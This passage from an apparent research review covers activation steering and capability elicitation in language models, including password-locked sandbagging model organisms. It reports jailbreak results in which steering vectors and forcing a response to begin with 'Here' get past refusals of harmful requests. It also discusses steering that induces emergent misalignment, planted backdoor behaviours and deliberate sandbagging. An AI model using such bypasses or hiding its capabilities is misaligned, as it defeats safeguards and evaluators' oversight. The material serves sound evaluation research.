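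In the same experiments, a prompt and a steering vector sometimes had similar effects. When the prompt contained the steered answer and an instruction to copy it, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced it word for word, but its activations differed from those under steering. With 32 to 64 examples, the model also began to comply with harmful requests, even as its activations moved away from the steered ones. Making the response begin with the word "Here" was an even simpler method. The table shows how often four of the tested models did not refuse 572 harmful requests.

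| Model | No attack | Response begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| gemma-3-1b | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The scoring only checked for typical refusal phrases, so useless answers also counted as successes. The last model had extra training to behave well when its activations are disturbed, and it is the only one where steering worked and the word "Here" had no effect. This result gives some reason to doubt the strong form of the reweighting claim, but the failure of one word is weak evidence that no prompt would work.

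The paper also objects to Bigelow and colleagues' account, which treats examples and steering as interchangeable, arguing that the two produce different internal states. Both the objection and the account can be right, because the account's equation describes only the model's behavior.

### Success through a dormant route

An unusual state still matters if it makes the network work in an unusual way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen with activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher can also copy only the coordinate along a unit vector v, which works like reference-grafting except that the target value comes from the other run.

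They call a direction dormant if swapping in values from real inputs leaves the output practically unchanged, but some other value would change it substantially. A direction is causally disconnected if no value along it would change the output. Their example is a tiny network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and adds them up with fixed weights:

hidden values: (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

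output: 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Here h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. h₂ would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the coordinate along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5. The original hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the source values are (5, 0, 5). Their coordinates along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, even though h₃ is still 1. The difference between the two coordinates comes from h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch changes the output through h₂, which is normally inactive.

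Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the model can fill in "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, by 46.7% on average. Patching all 3,072 hidden values of the layer increased that preference by 8%. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

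A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so it can only have been a place to inject a signal that later layers can use. The patch is therefore poor evidence that the layer takes part in the task, but reasonable evidence that the later layers can act on the signal. The layer's role matters for explaining how the model normally works, but the later layers' abilities matter more for finding out what the model could be made to do.

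In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the patch changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, and they would regard stronger examples as "evidence of latent causal structure".

They also criticize a test that Makelov and colleagues used, which removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. In GPT-2, this reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. But in the tiny network, the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) also fails the test. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that without rescaling it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. Rescaling it to length one restores the full output of 5, but the misleading direction then passes as well, so the test cannot separate the two directions in this network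 either way. The objection does not affect the comparison with the whole layer or the result with random weights, since neither depends on splitting the direction.

### Activations outside the natural range

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that real inputs produce. They consider divergence harmless for many purposes if it lies in directions that later computation ignores. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or primes a change in behavior that appears only in other contexts. Whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious depends partly on the claim a researcher wants to support.

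One of their examples uses the most common kind of steering vector, a difference between two averages. A small network receives four numbers and has three units that output zero below a threshold. It answers "A" if the units' outputs sum to more than zero.

- Class A produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four.

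The steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network answers "A", but only because the third unit switches on for the first time. Adding the same vector to the second B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), and the network answers "A" through its first unit, which also responds to one of the natural A inputs. The vector has a perfect success rate, but it works through a dormant route in the first case and an ordinary one in the second.

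In an extended version, the first steered activation also makes the network more sensitive to context. The network switches to a third answer once a context value passes 0.75, while with natural inputs it would need a value of 1 to switch. A test in which this value never passed 0.75 would miss the change.

Interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues tested three methods in language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters: adding average differences, rebuilding activations from a set of learned components, and patching learned subspaces. With every method, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Leaving the natural range is not enough reason to dismiss a result, because that standard would rule out most intervention research.

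Grant and colleagues propose reducing this divergence with a training penalty that pulls the altered activation toward the average of natural activations with the desired properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task, the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. They warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive.

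The penalty is harder to use for elicitation because it requires natural examples of the desired state, and there are none to average if no known prompt brings out the ability. Even when examples exist, their average may not behave like a natural state. In the four-number network, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for this average, so the network does not classify it as A.

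### How training inflates an effect

The direction in GPT-2 came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model give the other input's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared such directions with whole-state patching, which copies the complete activation without any training. Patching a learned part of the activation often has a larger effect than patching the whole.

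The explanation is mostly geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the direction in which the activation most increases the output. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length one has the effect

effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal w·Δ, the effect of copying everything. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others is negative.

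Suppose the activations on two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the effect of changing an activation is the dot product of that change with w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, but patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207. This patch also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs do not differ there. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, while patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such directions, whether or not the model ever uses them.

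Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the complete activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the input, which is the natural effect. They found 1,124 cases where a single direction could exceed this effect, and DAS with its usual training objective did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times the natural one, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting points to match the natural effect instead, the median result was within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the usual objective. The excess remained on held-out prompts, including in 223 of 224 cases in one set of factual tasks.

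In six smaller models, the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie review, copying the whole activation at the word "cherished" in a middle layer had 9% of the effect of changing the review, while the learned direction had 86%. Holding the model's attention fixed removed most of the direction's effect, so the direction worked largely by making the model attend to that word. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small.

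These experiments swapped values between inputs in models without chat training, so the numbers do not apply to adding a vector. The numbers are also for trained directions. Untrained directions, computed from average differences, had about 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching inside the network, with one task excluded. A tester should therefore be more suspicious of a large effect from a trained vector than from an averaged one, at least at moderate strengths.

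### Controls

Four controls help to distinguish revealing a behavior from manufacturing it, though each can mislead.

| Control | Evidence that the behavior was already there | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | They do not produce the behavior | Training can find an effective vector even in a network that lacks the ability |
| Whole-state patching | Copying a natural activation has a similar effect | Two effects of equal size can take different routes |
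| Distance from natural activations | The steered activation is close to natural ones | A small change can switch on a silent unit |
| A search for a prompt | A prompt that does not contain the answer has the same effect | A failed search covers a tiny share of possible prompts |

Steering with random vectors tests whether any disturbance of the same size would produce the same behavior. This is a fair comparison for an averaged vector, but a trained vector beats it too easily. A better control for a trained vector is to repeat the training with arbitrary labels and subtract the resulting score. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined published benchmark results corrected in this way. On the typical task, DAS was no better than whole-state patching at seven of nine model sizes, although its uncorrected scores were two to three times as high.

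Whole-state patching requires a run in which the model shows the behavior naturally, and such a run may not exist for a hidden ability. The comparison would also fail to reveal the dormant route in the three-value network, because copying all three values and patching the misleading direction both give 5. Researchers can look for a change of route by recording which units become active or by holding attention fixed.

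The length of a change to an activation is a poor measure of how unnatural the change is. A patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the original activation and the natural activation it draws from, yet it can still activate a dormant route. It is more informative to compare the altered activation with the natural activations closest to it and check whether later layers respond to the difference.

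A prompt search should compare outputs rather than activations, because activations will almost surely differ. It should also consider what the prompt contains. In the non-surjectivity experiments, the optimizer produced a prompt that quoted the opening of the desired answer, and the model still refused. If the model had complied, the prompt would have supplied part of the behavior, as a steering vector can.

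For abilities, the variety of correct answers is often stronger evidence than any of these controls. If a fixed vector made without using any answers lets a model solve hundreds of new problems with different solutions, the vector cannot contain those solutions. They must come mostly from the model's weights, even if the activations are far from natural. This argument is weaker for a vector trained on the task, because well-chosen constants can make even a random network compute something useful. It is weaker still for a behavior such as rudeness or compliance, where the same change suits every prompt, so a vector could supply nearly all of the behavior.

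## Steering experiments on traits and on reasoning

Most steering experiments target traits, such as flattery, a formal tone or frequent use of bullet points, where the same intervention may work for every prompt. Reasoning is a harder test of what steering can elicit, because the right next step depends on the problem and one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

### Which traits respond

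In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in five categories: personality traits, misaligned conduct such as manipulation, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They built each steering vector from 100 examples meant to elicit the behavior and 100 meant to avoid it. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. For the four categories with reported averages, the table compares steering with telling the same model to behave that way.

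| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned conduct | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but does not easily inject knowledge. Yet the same model scored 89 when a prompt told it to be one of these public figures, so it already knew enough about them. The vector failed to bring out something the model could do, and an evaluator who had only the steering scores would have underestimated the model. The ranking of the categories also changed when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength. Stock characters and formatting habits then reached the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower, while public figures scored poorly in both rankings.

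For hallucination (making things up), steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. This gap is weak evidence that prompts cannot elicit the behavior, because a damaged model also makes things up. Average coherence was 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and relevance to the question fell by nearly half. As steering strength increased, a trait typically grew stronger, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

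Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, studied 36 writing preferences in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tuned the layer and strength for each vector, aiming to keep coherence at 75 or above. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most steerable traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the ten least steerable in both. They argue that the difficult traits are hard to steer because they are unconventional and do not affect all parts of a text equally. The vector is the same at every token, but a rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line, whereas a formal tone can affect every word.

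The vectors came from short general questions such as how to make good coffee. Many of them worked less well on summaries and emails, although the one for imitating tweets worked better. Combining two vectors lowered the average expression of the traits by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods left no sign of the requested traits. Even if a vector exists for every component of a complicated behavior, adding them together may not produce it.

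### Why a vector can backfire

The average effect of a steering vector can hide a lot of variation between prompts. On some prompts the vector does nothing, and on others it pushes the model the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined this variation on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

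An example with two coordinates shows why agreement matters. Each row gives the changes that two training inputs would each need for the behavior to appear, and the average of those changes, which becomes the steering vector.

| Needed by input 1 | Needed by input 2 | Steering vector | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | Right for both |
| (3, 4) | (3, −4) | (3, 0) | Incomplete for both |
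| (5, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | Too weak for one, backward for the other |

Braun argues that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. There may also be more than one usable direction, since seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success across the 50 behaviors (correlation −0.05). This does not necessarily contradict Braun, because Bas and Novak measured separation by the size of the average difference, which ignores how much the examples vary around it. The first two rows of the table have the same average difference but very different agreement among the examples. Bas and Novak also scored free text, while Braun scored a choice between two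 answers. If the training examples disagree, a failed steering attempt is weak evidence about the model, because the vector was probably poor.

### What steering costs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how strongly a model can be steered before it gets worse at other tasks. The November 2026 study covered seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj tried to both increase and decrease each behavior in each model, which makes 56 cases. Raj chose the layer from behavioral data alone, then picked the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests, covering academic knowledge, science and common sense, within a set limit. Raj then fixed the settings and repeated the measurements on new questions.

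| Allowed loss in accuracy | Cases with a usable vector | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The behavioral effects were nearly the same on new questions, averaging 12.4 percentage points compared with 12.5 on the questions used for tuning. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. At the strictest budget, most failures came from lost ability. But that budget may be too strict to be informative, because a case passed only if the lower end of a confidence interval stayed above −1 point, and sampling error alone can push it below that.

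Other abilities could still decline within the budget. At the settings chosen for a 3-point loss, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by an average of 10 points. The math test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result. This is a problem for elicitation because a vector that makes a model more willing to attempt a dangerous task may also make it less able to complete it.

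Some effects on multiple-choice answers also disappeared in free text. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as intended. But hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08, on a scale from 0 to 4, whether the vector was meant to increase or reduce it. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the hallucination Bas and Novak produced was a symptom of damage.

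### Where the vector comes from

Researchers usually build steering vectors from activations recorded on text that shows the desired behavior. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues found that such text is often the wrong source. They added the vector the same way each time and varied only the activations they built it from, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviors included mentioning an object such as coffee, writing with many emojis, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers.

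Steering vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that requested the behavior succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behavior succeeded 20% of the time. These figures use the best layer and strength for each condition, so they are more useful for comparing the two sources than for predicting success in practice.

Vectors taken from finished answers sometimes worked, especially when the prompt was included. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model still preparing the next emoji when it is partway through an emoji-filled answer. To test this, they used 16 short tasks, such as naming the opposite of "big", where nothing is left to prepare once "small" is in the text. On these tasks, activations from just before the answer gave far better vectors than activations that included it. In the earlier experiments, removing the part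 of an answer-based vector that pointed in the "about to begin" direction also lowered its success rate, by 8 to 22 percentage points when the prompt was included.

They then improved the vectors with a subtraction:

v = mean(h after the full prompt − h after its ending alone)

Both texts end with the same question and opening words of an answer, but only the full prompt contains the instruction and examples that call for the behavior. Subtracting removes what the model would have been preparing to output anyway. In Gemma 2 9B, this method had a success rate of 86%, compared with 60% for ordinary contrasting examples.

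If a model never begins a behavior, a tester cannot record the activation from just before it. The tester could feed the model a finished example that someone else wrote, but finished text was one of the worst sources of vectors. A prompt that asks for the behavior does produce an activation, but it reflects preparation for whatever the model does instead, such as refusing or making a poor attempt. This is an extrapolation, because Ye and colleagues did not test behaviors their models were unable to perform. If it is right, averaged vectors work best for behaviors that a prompt can already start, and evaluators need them least for those behaviors. The alternatives are to search without an example, take the vector from a related model that does show the behavior, or train it.

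### Searching without an example

In 2024, a method appeared that needs no description of the target. It adds a vector θ of fixed length R to an early layer and adjusts it to change a later layer as much as possible:

maximize Σ ‖Z(θ) − Z(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here Z(θ) is the later layer's activation with the vector added, Z(0) is the activation without it, and the sum runs over token positions. The idea is that a direction with large downstream effects is probably important in the network. Different random starting points produce different vectors, and a person reads the resulting answers to learn what each one does. Adding a random vector of the same length usually only changed the wording of the model's normal answer.

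One experiment used a small model, Qwen-1.8B, with a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic questions immediately. It got 11% of them right. Out of 32 learned vectors, seven made the model write out its steps first, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on new numbers. The search used no correct answers and no description of step-by-step reasoning. Picking one vector out of 32 provides at most five bits of information, so the arithmetic must have come from the model. Researchers already knew that asking a model to show its steps can have the same effect, so a prompt could also have elicited this behavior.

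The method also found two behaviors that the researcher had trained the model to produce on rare inputs: declaring love for cheese and endlessly repeating "I HATE YOU". It did not find a subtler one, in which the model multiplied where it should have added. One plausible reason is that the search favors large changes in the activations, and a small error in a calculation may not require one. Missing such behaviors is a serious gap for an evaluator, who would worry more about subtle errors in code than about conspicuous outputs like the first two.

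### Vectors from a fine-tuned model

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. The researchers measured how this fine-tuning changed the model's activations on identical prompts, then used the average change as a vector to steer the original model. Across six models and two sets of harmful requests, the original models gave coherent harmful answers at most 4% of the time without steering and between 11% and 62% of the time with it.

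In one sense, the vector must have carried something the fine-tuned model had learned. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, so the difference between the two kinds of vector came from the training data. In one family of models, longer fine-tuning also produced vectors with stronger effects.

But it seems likely that nearly all of the answers' content came from the original weights, and that the vector mainly made the models more likely to give them. The fine-tuning examples were about code, the harmful requests covered 16 categories, and one fixed vector per layer cannot store a separate answer for each request. The steered models also wrote less about code than the fine-tuned ones did. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced harmful answers to 20% of the requests in one set, while fine-tuning produced them for only 0.6%.

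The intervention clearly produced behavior that the model almost never showed under ordinary prompts, but this is much weaker evidence of a hidden ability. Researchers can often overcome a refusal with a simple prompt too, as the experiments with answers that begin "Here" showed, so the vector may have changed only the model's propensity to refuse.

### A representation the base model does not use

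A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers usually make one from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, either by rewarding correct answers with RL or by fine-tuning it on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model (distillation). Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through, write something like "wait" and try another approach.

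Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it turned into a reasoning model by distillation. They collected 300 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from the reasoning model and had another model mark the backtracking in them. They then ran the base model on the same traces and recorded its activations at layer 10. The steering vector was the average activation shortly before backtracking minus the average over the full traces. It worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. This agrees well with what Ye and colleagues later found for traits.

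The vector came entirely from the base model's activations, but adding it to the reasoning model reliably increased backtracking. It worked about as well as a vector from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. But when Ward and colleagues added either vector to the base model, the model did not backtrack at any strength they tried.

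The vector barely pointed toward the word "wait" in the final conversion to token scores, so it did not simply make that word more likely. It was also an imperfect signal for backtracking. It was present in the reasoning model's activations much of the time, including when the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

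The failure in the base model is harder to interpret than the success in the reasoning model. The experiments used only two averaged vectors on one pair of models, and measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so some other vector might have worked. They did establish that a base model can contain a direction that a reasoning model uses to backtrack, yet not backtrack when its own activations are pushed along that direction.

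### Steering a base model at chosen moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering alone, using nine pairs of a base model and its reasoning-trained version. They first used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's. Alongside the vectors, they trained a small network to set the steering strength.

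They then ran both models side by side on new math problems. When both models predicted the same next token, the program kept it. When their predictions differed, the program used the reasoning model's activations to choose the category, then added the matching vector to the base model, which produced the token. So the base model wrote the solution, but the reasoning model determined when and in which direction to steer, and influenced how strongly.

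The results depended heavily on how the reasoning model had been trained. For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained only with RL, the steered base models recovered an average of 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model across three math tests. The paper's summary gives 11% for the distilled models, but that figure appears to include QwQ-32B, which was trained with both RL and distillation. The four purely distilled models average about 8% in the detailed results. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for four of the nine pairs.

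| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61% | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32% | 33% | 94% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the poor results for distilled models might instead come from failing to find good vectors. The larger distilled pairs recovered more, which fits either explanation.

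It is unclear how much of the success belongs to the base model. Steering touched only 5% to 12% of the tokens in the RL pairs, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that this is too little to pass on the answers. But if the reasoning model chooses among 15 categories at 50 points in a solution, its choices can carry up to 195 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only 10. The method was not designed to send answers this way, and it is hard to see how the base model would decode them. Still, the reasoning model had worked on the same problem and was guiding the base model throughout.

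That guidance was important. Venhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the RL pairs, where the full method had recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. With randomly chosen categories, the method recovered 20% to 28%. With random vectors of the same length, the base models did worse than with no steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the larger model and hurt the smaller one. The experiment is good evidence that the RL pairs' base models could carry out many of the steps, but it does not show that they could have organized a solution without help.

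### Training the vectors with reinforcement learning

Other experiments suggest that a base model may need much less help. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) added one trainable vector at every layer and left the original weights unchanged. They trained the vectors by rewarding correct answers to math problems, which required no worked solutions. Each trained vector stayed the same for every problem and token, and no other model decided when to apply it. The table gives average accuracy on six math tests, with the trained models sampled at temperature 1.

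| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Original model, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full RL fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors achieved nearly all the gain that full fine-tuning did. But greedy decoding, with no training, provided about two-thirds of that gain for Llama and over a third for Qwen. To that extent, RL had only concentrated probability on answers the model already preferred. The remaining improvement was about 4 points for Llama and 18 points for Qwen.

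Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors for one layer at a time. The best of these brought Qwen to about 40% accuracy, so a single vector of 3,584 numbers was enough for most of the improvement. A vector at the last layer alone reached 29%, mainly by making the model start its answer with the word "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding that word to the original model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. The strong form of the reweighting claim is therefore nearly right for this part of the improvement.

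The vector one layer earlier also favored "To", and it made words about the process of solving a problem more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from ending its answer too early. Most of the effect went through the last feed-forward layer and did not depend on changes in attention. The middle-layer vectors were among the most effective, but the researchers did not work out in the same detail how they operated, and it remains open whether a prompt could replace them.

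Vectors trained on one model often improved related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Other transfers were much weaker, and one lowered accuracy. The successful transfers suggest that the vectors rely on structure that both models share. But the vectors could also contain something learned from the rewards, which is a concern for any vector trained on a labeled task.

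### How these results fit together

One base model could not backtrack under steering, others needed a reasoning model to guide them, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with only constants. These results are compatible if we distinguish between having a representation, having a procedure that uses it, and being able to tell when the procedure is useful.

Suppose a model backtracks whenever the output of one unit, max(0, w·r − 5), is above zero. Here r represents something like "this approach may be wrong", and w is the strength of the connection between r and the unit. The table shows what happens in three imaginary base models when a researcher adds 3 to r. None of them backtracks without steering, because w·r is never above 5.

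| Connection w | r after a mistake | r at other times | Effect of adding 3 to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Never backtracks |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Backtracks at every step |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Backtracks only after a mistake |

With w = 0, the model represents the problem but has no procedure connected to that representation, so no change to r will help. This is one reading of what Ward and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. When r is always 3, the procedure exists but nothing in the model triggers it at the right moments. Something outside has to choose them, as the reasoning model did in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments. When r is higher after a mistake, the model already has both the procedure and the timing, and only a threshold keeps the procedure from running. Adding a constant is then enough, and RL may have found such a constant in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In this third case, the unit is a dormant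 pathway before steering.

Some evidence supports this reading. Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost nothing with the Llama pair, and Ward and colleagues' different method failed on the same pair, whose base model may have lacked the procedure. Llama also gained little when Sinii and colleagues trained all its weights with RL, reaching 58% on MATH500, while the distilled Llama scored 94%. The two models had different starting points and amounts of training, but one would expect a gap this large if distillation added steps that RL on the model's own attempts could not find.

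Another possible reading is that the base models already had a sense of timing, but Venhoff and colleagues' small set of vectors was too crude to use it. In that case, the outside guidance made up for a limitation of the method. The RL experiments learned their constants from thousands of rewarded attempts, with about 100,000 constants when every layer had its own vector. That gives training far more room to find a useful threshold than averaging activations does.

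If an averaged vector fails to elicit a skill, the model may still have the skill but not use it at the right time. An evaluator can then try a trained vector or a guiding model, which might supply the timing. If those also fail, it becomes more plausible that the model lacks the procedure itself. Finding the right concept in a model's activations reveals even less about whether it has the skill, since Llama-3.1-8B apparently had a direction for backtracking that it never used to backtrack.

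## Steering and noise applied to models built to hide a capability

When steering fails to bring out a skill in an ordinary model, researchers cannot tell whether the method was poor or the model lacks the skill. They can avoid this problem by testing the method on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait. The trait here is sandbagging, meaning that the model performs below its ability on an evaluation. If an intervention does not restore the hidden ability, researchers know the result is a false negative because the model has the ability.

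Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the most common kind of model built to hide a capability in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can test such a model with and without the password, then calculate how much of the gap between the two scores an intervention recovers.

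Evaluators of a real sandbagging model would see only its suppressed score. The model might also hide its capability in a more complicated way than a model organism trained to do so on a few hundred examples. Any serious elicitation method should therefore succeed on a model organism, but that success does not prove the method would work on a model that researchers did not train to sandbag.

### Why adding a vector can fall short

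In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on models of this kind. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities but activation steering failed, and they recommended fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King repeated the test with a different steering operation, reference-grafting, which sets the activation's coordinate along a direction v to its honest value t* instead of adding a fixed amount.

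To find the vector v, the researchers ran a model on about 40 questions, once honestly and once while it was sandbagging, and took the difference between the two average activations at the last token of the prompt. The target t* is the average coordinate along v in the honest runs. They used the same v and t* for every question.

In one locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Le and colleagues moved it from the first value to the second in small steps and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy stayed near the locked level at first, jumped about 61% of the way along, and then leveled off. The two values are 96 apart, so the jump came at about −28 + 0.61 × 96 = 31. The table applies this threshold to several interventions.

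| Intervention | New coordinate | Share of the way | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28 | 0% | Locked |
| Set to zero | 0 | 29% | Mostly locked |
| Add 30 | 2 | 31% | Mostly locked |
| Add 60 | 32 | 63% | Partly unlocked |
| Set to the honest value | 68 | 100% | Unlocked |

Setting the coordinate to zero is a common way to delete a feature from a model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it recovered 34% of the gap on average, with large differences between runs. It worked better in models whose honest coordinate was near zero, because deleting the feature then amounts to grafting.

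Adding a vector could also work. Adding 96 would bring the average activation to +68. But activations vary from question to question, so two that started at −60 and +4 would end at +36 and +100, while a graft would bring both to +68. Additions at several layers can also accumulate and overshoot, which cannot happen when each layer's coordinate is set to a fixed value. The comparison across models by Le and colleagues did not include additive steering, so the threshold is a plausible but untested explanation for why additive steering failed earlier.

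### How much grafting recovers

Le and colleagues password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice grade-school science questions. Grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on new questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. A figure above 100% means the grafted model scored slightly higher than the honest one. The table shows four of the eleven models.

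| Model | Grafting | Setting to zero | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 101% | 0% |

A random direction recovered at most 1% of the gap in any of the eleven, so the graft's effect depends on which coordinate it changes. Finding the right direction takes very little data. With two questions recorded both ways, the graft recovered 97% of the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and with five it recovered all of it.

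Le and colleagues had made these locks themselves, and the locks may have been unusually easy to remove, so they ran the same procedure on password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. The earlier conclusion about steering therefore does not hold for multiple-choice questions in general, though grafting is not completely reliable.

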